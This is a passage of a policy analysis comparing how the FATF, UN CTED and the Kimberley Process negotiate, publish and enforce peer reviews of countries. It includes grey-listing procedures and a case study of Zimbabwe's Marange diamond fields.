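Bulgaria's failed attempt is the best evidence that the rule can protect assessors. Like Estonia, Bulgaria wanted a higher rating for financial intelligence, and ten delegations agreed. But its intelligence unit still worked on paper, lacked staff and software, and had a backlog of reports of suspicious activity. Five delegations and MONEYVAL's scientific expert sided with the assessors, and the rating stayed low. Bulgaria had fewer supporters than Estonia, but the larger difference was that more governments argued against it.

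Members also negotiate ratings during follow-up to an evaluation, when a country asks for a better technical rating after changing its laws. In December 2022, reviewers from Albania and Azerbaijan found that Lithuania's rules on company ownership still had several material faults. Four delegations spoke in favour of a higher rating, nobody clearly opposed it, and the Plenary raised the rating to largely compliant. MONEYVAL then noted that the text would need some modifications, in part "to justify the upgrade". This reverses the proper order, in which the analysis determines the rating.

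Peers are sometimes stricter than the review team. In May 2022, MONEYVAL's members discussed the team's proposal to rate Moldova's rules on virtual assets partially compliant. Georgia thought this too generous. Albania agreed, because it had received the same rating with a law in place, and Moldova had no law. The Plenary lowered the rating to non-compliant.

### The Counter-Terrorism Committee and the Kimberley Process

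CTED's drafts have less protection, because the Committee's 15 members can amend them before adoption. The members decide by consensus, as the Security Council's subsidiary committees generally do. The visited state attends CTED's presentation of its preliminary findings, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee.

The FATF needs consensus to change the assessors' text, whereas the Committee needs it to adopt a report at all. A government that dislikes a paragraph about itself or an ally can therefore hold out until the other members soften it. The Committee's outline of the procedure also does not require a member to stand aside when its own country's report comes up. CTED's drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the adopted reports to see how often members soften the text.

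The Kimberley Process has no ratings to bargain over, so the difficulty comes after the visiting team has reported. The participating governments can suspend a country or impose conditions on its exports only by consensus, so one or a few of them can block either step, as they did for a time over Zimbabwe. A team can therefore report serious violations frankly and see nothing happen. Taking the bargaining out of the FATF's reports may likewise only move it to a later stage.

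### Accuracy or agreement

One defence of letting governments negotiate is that it keeps ratings consistent across countries. Assessors who have studied one country in depth may not know how strictly other teams judged the same fault, but the Plenary does. Delegations used this argument both to raise Bulgaria's rating on terrorist funds and to lower Moldova's. It also came up over Liechtenstein, where the doubts concerned money from tax evasion abroad. MONEYVAL's executive secretary pointed out that reports on much larger financial centres had paid very little attention to that threat.

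Consistency with earlier reports is a good reason for a Plenary debate, but if those reports were too generous, matching them repeats the mistake. The country asking for a better rating also tends to choose the comparison, and it will not choose a report that makes it look bad. Members debating Liechtenstein could hardly reopen the reports on the larger financial centres, so the easiest way to treat every country alike was to be equally mild.

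The other defence is that a government is more likely to accept and act on a report it has helped to shape. This has some merit, because a country that has commented on two drafts and met the assessors in person can't easily complain that the findings took it by surprise, and it will have corrected real mistakes. But these benefits come from a fair hearing and don't require a higher rating. Bulgaria lost its argument over financial intelligence, and the Plenary still adopted the report at the same meeting and set a date for Bulgaria to report back.

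The charge that Plenaries trade accuracy for agreement therefore seems partly right. They leave the great majority of ratings unchanged, and some of their changes are probably corrections. For Monaco and Lithuania, though, the recorded reasons for the higher rating are weaker than the reasons against it. There may also be bargaining that no published record could reveal, because assessors who expect to lose in the Plenary have a reason to propose the higher rating from the start.

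A modest reform would be to publish the assessors' proposed rating beside the final one whenever the two differ, along with the Plenary's reasons. Because the team agrees its ratings jointly, this would not reveal any individual assessor's view, and delegations would have to justify generous ratings to people who were not at the meeting. MONEYVAL has, if anything, become less open. Its 2022 records name the delegations on each side of most disputes, while its December 2025 record reports the decision to lower Serbia's rating without identifying who argued for it.

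## Publishing reports or keeping them confidential

The FATF publishes its finished reports in full, including the ratings. CTED and the Kimberley Process mostly circulate theirs among governments and partner organisations. These practices can change. The Kimberley Process now publishes statistics it once kept from outsiders, while the Counter-Terrorism Committee no longer publishes a type of report it used to put online.

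| | FATF | Kimberley Process | CTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The state's own account** | Confidential | Annual report goes to participants and observers; wider release needs the state's permission | National reports public for 2001 to 2006, later ones closed |
| **The reviewers' report** | Public, with ratings | Participants and observers; rarely public | Desk assessment to the state only; visit report to UN partners, minus what the state withholds |
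| **Figures and overviews** | Part of the public report | Trade, production and certificate counts public | Global surveys until 2021 |

### What the FATF releases

The FATF controls publication even when a regional body wrote the report. Under the April 2022 draft of its procedures, members and others in the network have two weeks after adoption to point out a serious fault, such as ratings that don't fit the analysis or credit for a law not yet in force. An objection proceeds only if at least two of them, excluding the assessed country, raise the same concern. The regional body may not publish the report until the FATF has dealt with the objection.

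Everything that leads up to an FATF report is confidential, including what the country submits. Nobody may release any of it without the consent of the country, the FATF and, if different, the document's author. This applies to the country's own officials too, so a ministry that dislikes a draft rating may not publish it to win sympathy at home.

The FATF is also selective in what it publishes about a country's progress after the report. For countries under regular follow-up, the lighter form of monitoring, it publishes only the analysis of changes to laws and rules, because the Plenary has not examined the country's other claims. A country can post those self-reported claims on its own website and ask the FATF to link to them.

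### What CTED releases

Once the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee has adopted a visit report, the visited state has 30 days to identify anything it prefers to keep confidential. The Committee's Executive Directorate (CTED) leaves this material out of the version for UN partners. The Committee's published procedure sets no test for such requests, so a preference is enough. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which runs aid programmes, learns of the findings earlier. Under CTED's 2018 guidelines, it sends an observer to hear CTED present the draft, but the observer leaves before the Committee discusses it.

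The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee counts 52 visit reports on a shared UN platform that opened in March 2020. That is about one report for every four visits CTED had made by September 2024, although many of those visits took place long before the platform opened.

Even the intended readers have found the arrangement confusing. *Continuity Amid Change* (Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe, 2021) drew on a survey, interviews, focus groups and workshops with diplomats, UN officials and civil society. People consulted for the paper did not know whether the platform held full reports or only recommendations, which UN bodies could open them, or what those bodies could do with the contents. This is a practical failure as well as a lack of openness, because CTED identifies gaps partly so that other organisations can help fill them.

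The system used to be more open. The reports that governments sent the Committee from 2001 to 2006 are still public, but the UN decided not to release later ones. CTED also produced global surveys from 2005 to 2021, which described progress and remaining gaps without publishing each state's assessment. The Security Council then discontinued the surveys.

A state can still choose to publish its own visit report. Finland published the report on CTED's April 2019 follow-up visit and, according to Bonnefont and colleagues, was the only state to have authorised full publication by November 2021. Hungary later released the report on its June 2025 visit.

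These are useful precedents, but a government knows what its report contains before it decides whether to publish, so the published reports are probably more favorable than the rest. A government also loses nothing by keeping its report confidential while nearly every other government does the same. If most states published, a refusal would start to look like an admission of poor compliance.

### What the Kimberley Process releases

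The diamond scheme's founders considered a more public system. *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010), a reform paper by a former insider, quotes an August 2001 draft of the founding document, according to which certification would be credible only with arrangements for transparency and accountability. The final text has seven provisions on cooperation and transparency, but all are about sharing information among participants.

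In 2010, the Kimberley Process kept its review reports on a members-only website and published summaries of some. Michelle Graff, editor of the trade magazine National Jeweler, complained in *The KP's trouble with transparency* (2013) that the scheme's public page on review visits offered only a spreadsheet of dates and participants, the latest from June 2011. The Kimberley Process has also posted short summaries of its monitoring working group's calls, but in November 2026 the newest one on the group's page was from March 2013.

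Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the communiqué that the participants agree at the end of each Plenary, which can contain very little detail. In the Kimberley Process' *Final Communique 2010 Jerusalem* (2010), the participants "noted the findings" of review visits to Belarus without saying what they were. The Kimberley Process (2013) announced that it had accepted reports on Lebanon, Switzerland, the United States and Vietnam, again without giving the findings. But the participants could evidently agree on a public finding when another body needed one. The 2013 communiqué has several paragraphs on Côte d'Ivoire, including a judgement that the country met the minimum requirements as far as a UN embargo on its diamonds allowed. The Security Council was waiting for that judgement before it reviewed the embargo.

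Even participants have sometimes waited a long time for a report. Around the December 2017 Plenary, campaigners complained that review mission reports were as much as two to three years late, according to National Jeweler's *Notes on a plenary*.

Partial disclosure can confuse outsiders more than silence would. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, a speech at the 2025 Plenary, Bin Sulayem (2025) described a matter between the Letšeng diamond mine in Lesotho and the Civil Society Coalition, and reminded everyone to be accurate and fair. He added that the letter he was discussing would go into the scheme's library but would not be made public. Readers of the speech therefore know there was a disagreement but can't judge who was right.

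### Opening the diamond statistics

Statistics are the main exception. In the early negotiations, some governments did not want to share production and trade figures even with each other. Russia treated its diamond production as a state secret, but by 2004 it had agreed to submit its data. The Kimberley Process first released global figures to the public in 2007. Its *Public Statistics Area* now gives each participant's production, trade and number of certificates about six months after the end of the year.

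This is close to a before-and-after test of the case for secrecy. Governments had warned of commercial harm, and some feared that the public would be confused if the scheme's figures differed from those of a customs service. Smillie concluded in 2010 that greater openness had come "without any apparent ill effect" and had ended accusations that the scheme was hiding its numbers. He advocated openness and did not measure its effects, so this is modest evidence. Publishing a table of carats is also easier than publishing criticism of the officials who compiled it. But the harm was supposed to be obvious, and a well-placed observer found none. The fear about customs figures seems particularly weak, because a mismatch between two official records is one of the best clues reviewers have.

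### What readers can do with a report

The FATF wants its evaluations to alert businesses, as well as governments, to weaknesses. A foreign bank that reads the report on Singapore learns that overseas companies can hold property there without registering, and can ask such customers who owns them even if Singapore hasn't changed the law. A journalist can ask a minister about the same passage. If CTED had told a government that its terrorism law was too broad, a defence lawyer making that argument in court could cite the report, but not if only the government and the UN had seen it.

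In the summer of 2009, a review mission that included the World Diamond Council found severe human rights violations in Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields. That December, Smillie recounts, Martin Rapaport, a prominent figure in the trade who had helped to design the scheme, wrote to the Council's president in protest. He objected that the Council had not told dealers what the mission found, although diamonds from Marange were reaching cutting centres with valid certificates. Honest buyers could avoid these stones only if they knew there was a reason to.

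Publication also lets outsiders check the reviewers. Anyone can compare two FATF reports and ask why similar faults led to different ratings, as they did within the report on Latvia. Outsiders can't do this with most of the diamond scheme's reviews, which have contained serious mistakes. One team took a year to produce its report on Ghana. By then, a much tougher UN report had revealed that conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire were passing through the country, which the team had missed. A prompt public report would have given people who knew that border a chance to object.

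Confidentiality also protects the organisation that runs the reviews. Smillie notes that review teams repeatedly found extremely weak internal controls in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone, but that the scheme made little progress on the problem in seven years. Because citizens of those countries had never read the recommendations, they could hardly press their governments or the scheme to act on them.

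The drawback of publishing reports is that governments fight harder over what they say. A published rating can affect how banks treat a country, and the FATF's public lists raise the stakes further. Some of the lobbying in MONEYVAL's Plenary is therefore a result of publication. Publishing is probably still better, since members of the Counter-Terrorism Committee can also soften a report, and in that case outsiders don't even see the softened version.

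### Candour, security and consent

Benson defends the diamond scheme's closed-door approach, arguing that it allows vigorous debate and that the goal is to get results, not simply to name and shame. Smillie reports a blunter argument, that governments would not open themselves to full scrutiny if their flaws became public. He replies that insiders can see most of the flaws anyway. This doesn't quite answer the argument, because an official may accept that colleagues know about a flaw and still refuse to discuss it if the details will appear in a newspaper.

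The more a state loses by withholding information, the less its candour probably depends on confidentiality. The FATF counts missing evidence against a country in its evaluations, so it can publish its reports and still expect answers. CTED cannot penalise silence in this way. An official who tells its team that two police databases don't connect is volunteering the information, and may not do so again after reading about it in the press. The Kimberley Process falls between the two. Its participants need access to the diamond market, so few would leave over a published report, though some might invite the next review team even later than they do now.

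Keeping reports confidential doesn't prevent public disputes either. In June 2013 a journalist wrote that the United States was failing to meet the scheme's minimum requirements. The State Department replied that the story was inaccurate and relied on a leaked copy of a recent review, and the journalist denied having a copy. Graff, writing in National Jeweler, thought the bickering made the whole industry look bad. Readers could have settled much of the dispute themselves if they had had access to the report.

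The security argument is strongest for CTED, whose teams inspect airports and border posts. A sentence about which crossing has no working scanner would be more useful to a smuggler than to a voter. But this is a reason to remove the sentence, and it hardly justifies withholding a recommendation to train more prosecutors. (Trade secrets in reviews of AI developers would call for the same distinction.)

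Getting states to consent is the harder problem. A government that fears publicity can refuse a CTED visit, so compulsory publication would probably deter the states that most need one. Bonnefont and colleagues doubt that Security Council members will soon give up the right to keep their own reports confidential. They urge states to share their reports voluntarily with partners inside and outside the UN, so that withholding one becomes the exception. The FATF avoids this problem because its members accept publication along with the rest of the rules, years before anyone knows what their next report will contain.

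### Publishing part of a report

The diamond scheme has tried a middle course. At the 2013 Plenary, participants decided to have the scheme's support staff ask each of them to allow publication of any part of its annual and review reports not reserved for members. Every release therefore needed a request and a government's agreement, and a busy or embarrassed ministry could prevent publication by not replying. Smillie had proposed that the scheme publish every report by default, with a working group setting the criteria for exceptions. Anyone who wanted secrecy would then have to justify it.

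Some information could be public even if the findings stay confidential. Graff asked the scheme for a calendar of review missions with the expected date of each report, and for redacted versions of the reports. Such a calendar would not reveal any state's weaknesses, but it would have made a delay of two or three years easy to notice. For CTED, Bonnefont and colleagues suggest more openness about the progress of the Committee's work with each visited state, even where the report remains confidential.

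A public summary with a closed annex would tell outsiders more, if the assessed state does not control the summary. Each year the Kimberley Process's chair circulates a draft resolution about the scheme for the UN General Assembly. According to Smillie, in 2009 Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted on removing every reference to themselves, and China wanted no mention of human rights. The resolution the Assembly adopted left out the issues that had occupied the scheme most for two years. To avoid this, the reviewers could write the summary in a fixed format, listing each recommendation and whether the state has carried it out. The state could ask to move a detail to the annex, but it would have to explain what harm publication would do, and someone else would decide.

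## What happens to a country after a bad review

When the FATF's Plenary adopts a report, the secretariat uses the final ratings to work out how closely the FATF should monitor the country. Numerical thresholds decide most of this, so nobody has to propose a penalty at this stage. The Kimberley Process has no such thresholds, so its participants must agree each time that a country deserves to lose its diamond trade. CTED has no thresholds or penalties.

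### The FATF's ladder

| Level | What puts a country there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular follow-up** | The default | The country grades its own progress after three years |
| **Enhanced follow-up** | Any one of: five partially compliant ratings; one non-compliant rating; a partially compliant rating on a core Recommendation; six moderate outcomes; one low outcome | Experts from other countries grade its progress after three years |
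| **Referral** | Any one of: 15 ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant; such ratings on three core Recommendations; nine outcomes rated moderate or low, at least two of them low; six low outcomes | Observation, usually for a year, and closer review if the country meets a test of importance |
| **Grey list** | Priority actions still unfinished after observation | A public listing, an agreed action plan and frequent progress reports |
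| **Call for action (the "black list")** | No political commitment to the plan, or too little progress on it | The FATF asks governments to have their banks make extra checks or, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures |

All the numbers are minimums from the FATF's October 2024 procedures. GIABA, the regional body for West Africa, uses the same ones (GIABA 2026). The six core Recommendations cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reporting suspicious transactions.

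Belgium's ratings show how the thresholds work. Assessors rated its effectiveness moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes and low on none. Six moderate ratings are enough for enhanced follow-up, so Belgium qualifies. Nine moderate or low ratings are enough for referral to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that manages the lists, but only if at least two are low. Belgium would have been referred if the assessors had rated two of its nine moderate outcomes low instead.

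A low rating can therefore harm a country far more than a moderate one, which helps explain why Bulgaria and Monaco contested their ratings in MONEYVAL's Plenary.

A country can also enter the review group for reasons other than its ratings. Any delegation in the FATF's network that has direct knowledge of a serious problem in a country, such as a persistent failure to cooperate with foreign investigators, can nominate that country. If the Plenary accepts the nomination, the country gets no observation period. Countries that stay out of the network or block the timely publication of their reports also face review.

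### Which referred countries come first

The review group gives priority to a referred country that meets any one of these conditions:

- it is an FATF member
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks
- its broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy, exceeds $10 billion

Belgium would qualify because it is a member. Other referred countries wait in a pool, where their regional bodies monitor them. The review group checks each year whether any of them now meets a condition, and it can start a closer review earlier if members raise concerns.

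The FATF wanted to go easier on countries that the UN classes as least developed, but two texts from October 2024 set opposite defaults. FATF (2024) announced that such a country would face active review only if members agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, a least developed country with more than $10 billion in broad money avoids active review only if members agree that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If members can't agree, the country avoids active review under the announcement but faces it under the procedures. Those under review normally get two years of observation instead of one.

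The FATF expects its changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. Listing fewer of them makes sense if the aim is to protect international finance, but it does less for people in a small, poor country whose officials are stealing from them.

### Three years to fix the priorities

Each new report comes with a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, the assessors' priority corrections. The FATF's President sends a member's roadmap to the responsible minister, who has the power to act on it, and the secretariat reminds the head of the country's delegation about it every year.

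The country has ten Plenary cycles, or about three years, to carry out the actions. The FATF also expects it to raise every rating of partially compliant or non-compliant to at least largely compliant. Each action then receives one of four grades:

| Grade | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| **Fully addressed** | Nothing |
| **Largely addressed** | Minor improvements |
| **Partly addressed** | Moderate improvements |
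| **Not addressed** | Major improvements, because the country has done nothing or almost nothing |

To pass, a country must fully or largely address every action. A government that completes 19 of 20 and only partly addresses the last does not pass.

Countries in regular follow-up grade themselves, while experts from other countries grade those in enhanced follow-up. Other members receive each self-assessment but normally discuss it only if the country admits it has not met the target. This saves work on the better performers, but it gives a government a reason to choose "largely" over "partly".

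If a country misses the target, the FATF's next step is a high-level mission to its ministers within six months. If the mission finds too little political commitment, or the country still has not finished by its next report, the FATF publicly declares that it does not sufficiently comply. The Plenary can then raise the question of suspending or ending its membership. (The FATF suspended Russia in 2023, but over the invasion of Ukraine, not a bad evaluation.)

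Even if a country has good ratings, the Plenary can order a new examination before the six-year cycle ends. It might do so if, for example, a court strips investigators of their powers or parliament repeals an important law.

### Getting onto the grey list

At the end of the observation period, a regional panel of experts from other governments, called a Joint Group, grades the country's progress. If the country has fully or largely addressed every priority action, it leaves the process without appearing on a list. Otherwise the panel revises the roadmap and sets a deadline for each remaining action. The FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to this plan, and the country goes on the grey list once the Plenary adopts the plan.

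The commitment makes a listing look voluntary, but a government that refuses to give one moves closer to the black list.

Bosnia and Herzegovina went through these stages in 18 months. Its evaluation report dates from December 2024, and the FATF put it under a one-year observation in February 2025, according to Dawn's *Global monitor puts Bosnia on 'grey list'* (2026). By June 2026 the country had a new national strategy and was making better use of financial intelligence. The FATF acknowledged this progress but still put it on the grey list, with nine areas to improve.

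Even after MONEYVAL's members raised one of Monaco's ratings, the country still needed "fundamental improvements", which means a low rating, in supervision, money-laundering cases and confiscation, according to the Council of Europe's *Monaco should step up its efforts to investigate and prosecute money laundering*. MONEYVAL's *Monaco Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2022) adds that the courts had imposed the available penalties for money laundering only once. Csúri's *MONEYVAL* (2023) reports that at least five other areas, including the use of financial intelligence, were rated moderate.

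MONEYVAL put Monaco in enhanced follow-up and told it to report back in December 2024. The FATF listed Monaco in June 2024, before that report was due. Monaco's action plan closely matched its weakest ratings. The country had to apply penalties more firmly, give its prosecutors and investigating judges more resources, and seize more property it suspected came from crime.

A grey listing does not oblige banks to do anything in particular. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) states that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence (extra checks on customers and transactions). The FATF asks governments to consider its findings when they analyse risk, and warns against cutting off whole classes of customers.

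The FATF can also use the process against a government that enforces the rules too harshly. Under the procedure GIABA sets out, others in the network can report that a country's rules on terrorist financing are disrupting legitimate charities. If the reports are serious enough, the Plenary can demand an explanation or issue a public statement. If the country is grey-listed, the Plenary can add the problem to the country's action plan. A government that harasses charities could therefore, in principle, stay on the list until it stops.

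### From the grey list to the black list

A grey-listed country normally reports at every second Plenary, or at every Plenary if it misses most of its deadlines. The FATF may find the country's progress insufficient about a year after its commitment, or at any time after that. The FATF then issues a public statement asking governments to have their financial institutions apply enhanced due diligence. If the country still does not act, the FATF can call for countermeasures.

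*International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, lists three countries on the black list in October 2026. For Myanmar, the FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence. For North Korea, it wants governments to close North Korean bank branches on their territory and end their own banks' correspondent relationships (accounts through which banks make payments for each other) with North Korean banks. It also calls for countermeasures against Iran, which has left most of its 2016 action plan undone.

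Missing a deadline does not automatically move a country to a harsher list. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. All their deadlines had expired by June 2026, but the FATF noted their continued progress and encouraged them to finish. It was less patient with Vietnam that October, when it expressed significant concern about the country's slow pace and threatened further steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the next Plenary. The FATF seems to care more about whether a government is still making progress than about whether it meets the dates in its plan. That is reasonable for Haiti, where the state barely controls the capital, but it also gives members room to be lenient with their friends, since every public statement needs the Plenary's consensus.

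### Leaving the grey list

The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026. In June, its Plenary had made an "initial determination" that all four had substantially completed their plans.

| Country | Commitment | Time to removal | One of the reforms the FATF credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democratic Republic of the Congo** | October 2022 | 4 years | Adequate resources for its financial intelligence unit |
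| **Bulgaria** | October 2023 | 3 years | An automated system for ranking suspicious transaction reports |
| **Monaco** | June 2024 | 2 years 4 months | More seizures of suspected criminal property |
| **Côte d'Ivoire** | October 2024 | 2 years | More money-laundering and terrorist-financing investigations and prosecutions |

Four years earlier, Bulgaria had lost the argument in MONEYVAL's Plenary because its intelligence unit still worked on paper and had a backlog of reports. Its new system addressed this problem.

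The June decision did not take any country off the list. Monaco's fourth progress report had just been adopted, but the country still needed an on-site assessment, according to *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026). In mid-October, Monaco was still waiting for the final decision (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the FATF also had to consider whether a public health emergency would make a visit unsafe.

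The visit normally lasts two days. Under the October 2024 procedures, the team has at least five members, who must already know the country's plan and progress. They meet a minister, the authorities and private businesses, and where relevant they visit the financial intelligence unit. They check that the reforms are in place, that the country is sustaining them and that the government intends to continue. The review group considers the team's report at its next meeting, and the Plenary then makes the final decision.

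Removal from the grey list shows that a country has done most of what its plan required. The next evaluation will have to assess whether its system now works well. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) therefore overstates the outcome by calling it "a clean bill of health". The two-day exit visit is long enough to catch a reform that exists only on paper, but it is far shorter than a full evaluation and produces no new effectiveness ratings. Several of the credited reforms are also increases in activity, such as more investigations or more requests to foreign authorities, which prove little on their own.

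### Losing the diamond trade

The Kimberley Process has a much blunter penalty. Removal takes a country off the list of participants, while suspension keeps it in the scheme but stops its certified exports. Either way, the immediate effect is that the country's diamond parcels no longer carry a valid certificate, so customs officers in Antwerp or Dubai turn them away without having to weigh any risks.

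The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo in 2004 because it could not explain its diamond exports, and the country had no lawful buyers for more than three years. The penalty suited the offence because the unexplained diamonds could be sold abroad only with the country's certificates, and its own small mining industry had much less to lose than the trade in those diamonds.

The Central African Republic was a harder case. Rebels seized the capital in March 2013, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country that May. This was the kind of conflict the scheme's founders had in mind, but the suspension penalized a state that had lost control of its mines and the many people who made a living digging for diamonds by hand. Mining continued, and a UN panel of experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country since the suspension. Partnership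 Africa Canada later traced some of the trade into Cameroon, a participant whose certificates could make the stones look legal.

In 2015 the participants agreed to let exports resume from areas that the government controlled and where armed groups were not systematically active. The first such area, around Berberati in the southwest, began exporting again in 2016. The suspension did not end completely until November 2024, more than 11 years after it began. Unlike a total ban, the zones gave the government a reason to restore control one district at a time. They also required officials to know which district a stone came from, which is hard to establish because stones are easy to smuggle across district boundaries.

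In both cases the facts were fairly clear and the country had few defenders. Participants found it much harder to agree on a penalty for Zimbabwe, where the government's own forces committed the violence.

### CTED's recommendations

CTED's findings lead to advice and, where possible, help. The team's preliminary assessment lists the technical assistance the state needs. Partner organisations that took part in the visit attend the presentation of this assessment, and CTED can tell organisations that design training or supply equipment about these needs, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee. Help can therefore start before the final report is finished, which matters when reports run late.

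The procedure ends once the state has sent its written update, due within nine months, and given an oral briefing if the Committee asks for one. Unlike the FATF's procedure, it has no scale for grading progress, so a state can meet the requirement by sending an update whether it has carried out two of its 72 recommendations or 60.

The Security Council could in theory impose sanctions on a state that ignored its duties under resolution 1373. That would take a separate political decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto, and it is not part of CTED's routine work.

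### Banks, customs services or nobody

The FATF leaves most of the enforcement to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on the day of the October removals, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, told American financial institutions that they should consider the updated lists when reviewing their policies. Each bank then decides what a grey listing means for its customers. One may ask a few more questions about a transfer from Haiti, while another may decide that business with Haiti isn't worth the trouble.

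This gives the FATF more reach than any inspectorate could have, but little control over how much a listing hurts or whom it hurts. Its warnings to banks against cutting off customers appear sincere, but governments fear the grey list partly because banks may ignore those warnings. Banks also don't have to reverse their decisions when a country is removed from the list.

The Kimberley Process has more control because it relies on customs services. A suspension means the same thing in every participating country and ends when the participants decide. But customs officers can stop only what passes through customs, so the penalty works best against a government that wants to sell through official channels.

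Nobody enforces CTED's findings, but other organisations sometimes punish the same failure. For example, resolution 1373 requires states to criminalise terrorist financing, and the FATF judges that Iran still does not do so adequately. This is one of the reasons for the countermeasures against Iran.

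## A worked case: the Kimberley Process and Zimbabwe's Marange diamonds

Zimbabwe passed its first Kimberley Process review in 2004. The visiting team concluded that the country's system could meet the scheme's requirements, but Zimbabwe had not yet begun to import or export rough diamonds, so the team could not test the system on any trade.

Two years later, news of a huge find at Marange, near the border with Mozambique, drew thousands of diggers. The ruling party, ZANU-PF, told people to help themselves, although unlicensed mining was illegal. In November 2006 the government sent in the police, who took bribes from diggers and profited by putting some of them to work, according to Merket and Weenink.

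A second team came in May 2007 and found that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements. It included two men from the diamond trade, Ernie Blom and Mark Van Bockstael (Golan, 2007, *KP Team Visiting Zimbabwe Following Smuggling Reports*). Simpson's Oxford doctoral thesis on the dispute, *Monitoring Marange*, shows that even the campaigners at Partnership Africa Canada thought the country's controls were in reasonable order when the team saw them. But by the second half of 2008 the diggers were back in large numbers, and a routine visit every five years or so could not catch a change that fast.

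### Eight months from the killings to the mission

In late October 2008 the army moved in to clear the fields. Human Rights Watch (2009) interviewed more than 100 people the following February, including miners, soldiers and medical staff, and concluded that the army had killed at least 214 miners in three weeks. Soldiers then took over much of the illegal digging.

The Kimberley Process held its 2008 Plenary in New Delhi during the second week of the operation. The participants noted "continuing challenges" in Zimbabwe and recommended more monitoring. They probably didn't yet know how bad the situation was. It was also unclear whether the killings fell within the scheme's mandate. That October, Partnership Africa Canada had written that the scheme had "absolutely no mandate" to investigate human rights abuse, but in December it called for Zimbabwe's suspension because of the killings.

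The review's statistical experts responded first. In January 2009 these experts, drawn from governments, industry and civil society, compared Zimbabwe's reported diamond production with its exports. They calculated that the country should be holding nearly a million carats but had no information on where the stones were. Meanwhile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been exporting far more industrial diamonds than its own mines could account for. The experts suggested that Zimbabwe stop trading until it could show that it met the scheme's requirements. Even so, the scheme's review mission did not arrive in Zimbabwe until 30 June 2009, eight months after the army's operation began.

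### What the 2009 mission found

The mission had ten members, according to Human Rights Watch. Kpandel Fayia, a Liberian geologist and former deputy mines minister, led it after several other African officials declined. The other members included officials from the United States, Canada, the European Community, Namibia and South Africa, as well as a Liberian environmental campaigner and a lawyer for the World Diamond Council. Brad Brooks-Rubin, the American official, told Simpson that he edited the final report and wrote much of it.

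Zimbabwean officials set the review team's schedule and assured the team that the security forces had dispersed the diggers without firing a bullet. The team got its best evidence outside that schedule. The US embassy put members in touch with Newman Chiadzwa, who lived in the area, and he took three of them into the fields early one morning. They reported illegal digging with soldiers stationed nearby. The next day Farai Maguwu, who ran a research group in the nearby city of Mutare, introduced the whole team to about a dozen victims of the violence. In all, the team recorded accounts from more than 25 victims and witnesses, and obtained documents confirming that police and soldiers had shot civilians.

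The review mission also gave figures for the missing diamonds. Golan (2009), in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*, reports a gap of 205,845 carats in 2007 (30% of the country's production) and 470,084 carats in 2008 (59%). Mission members saw three soldiers overseeing illegal miners as they washed gravel.

The review system was at its best here in finding facts, but it did much less to protect the people who helped. The authorities forced Chiadzwa from his home and seized his property. When the participants met that November, he came with the Zimbabwean delegation and publicly retracted what he had told the team.

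The mission also had to apply a standard that was not written for what it had found. Cecilia Gardner, the industry's representative, told the jewellery trade magazine JCK in an interview, *Report from Zimbabwe*, that the team was "not competent" to address allegations of human rights violations. The final report dealt with them through the minimum requirements. The team argued that a government whose own forces ran the smuggling did not have adequate internal controls, and that extreme violence was not a "proportional" penalty for illegal mining. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because the requirement is for suitable penalties in law, and the team accepted that Zimbabwe's laws provided them.

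At its closing meeting on 4 July, the team asked the government to halt production and exports at Marange, withdraw the army and investigate the abuses. The interim report of 21 July called for Zimbabwe to suspend itself from all trade in rough diamonds, or for the other participants to suspend it for at least six months if it refused. The final report, in October, kept suspension as an option and recommended an independent monitor and a separate investigation of the violence.

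### Why a work plan followed

When the participants met in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009, they accepted the mission's central finding but did not suspend Zimbabwe. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* of 5 November repeats the mission's conclusion that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance".

The most obvious reason Zimbabwe was not suspended is that suspension needed consensus, and Zimbabwe had allies. One was the Kimberley Process chair, Bernhard Esau, Namibia's deputy mines minister, who had visited Harare before the Plenary and told the media that the mission's findings would not be taken seriously. After the head of the monitoring group rebuked him, he said that the visit had been bilateral and that he had decided nothing. The committee that handles suspensions was no more likely to support one, because it was chaired by India, whose cutting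 industry wanted the stones. The matter went back to the monitoring group, led by the European Union, which negotiated a plan with Zimbabwe instead.

Other arguments against suspension were stronger. Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010) points out that the Marange stones did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, so the scheme had a weak legal basis for punishing anyone. If Zimbabwe left, the scheme would lose what influence it had, and less scrupulous buyers might move in. A full suspension would also have hit Rio Tinto's Murowa mine, which even the review team thought was well run.

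Under the compromise, which was new to the scheme, Zimbabwe remained a participant and could export from its other mines, but no Marange diamond could leave the country without a monitor's approval. According to a leaked American cable that Simpson quotes, the EU's ambassador in Harare thought this amounted to much the same as suspension.

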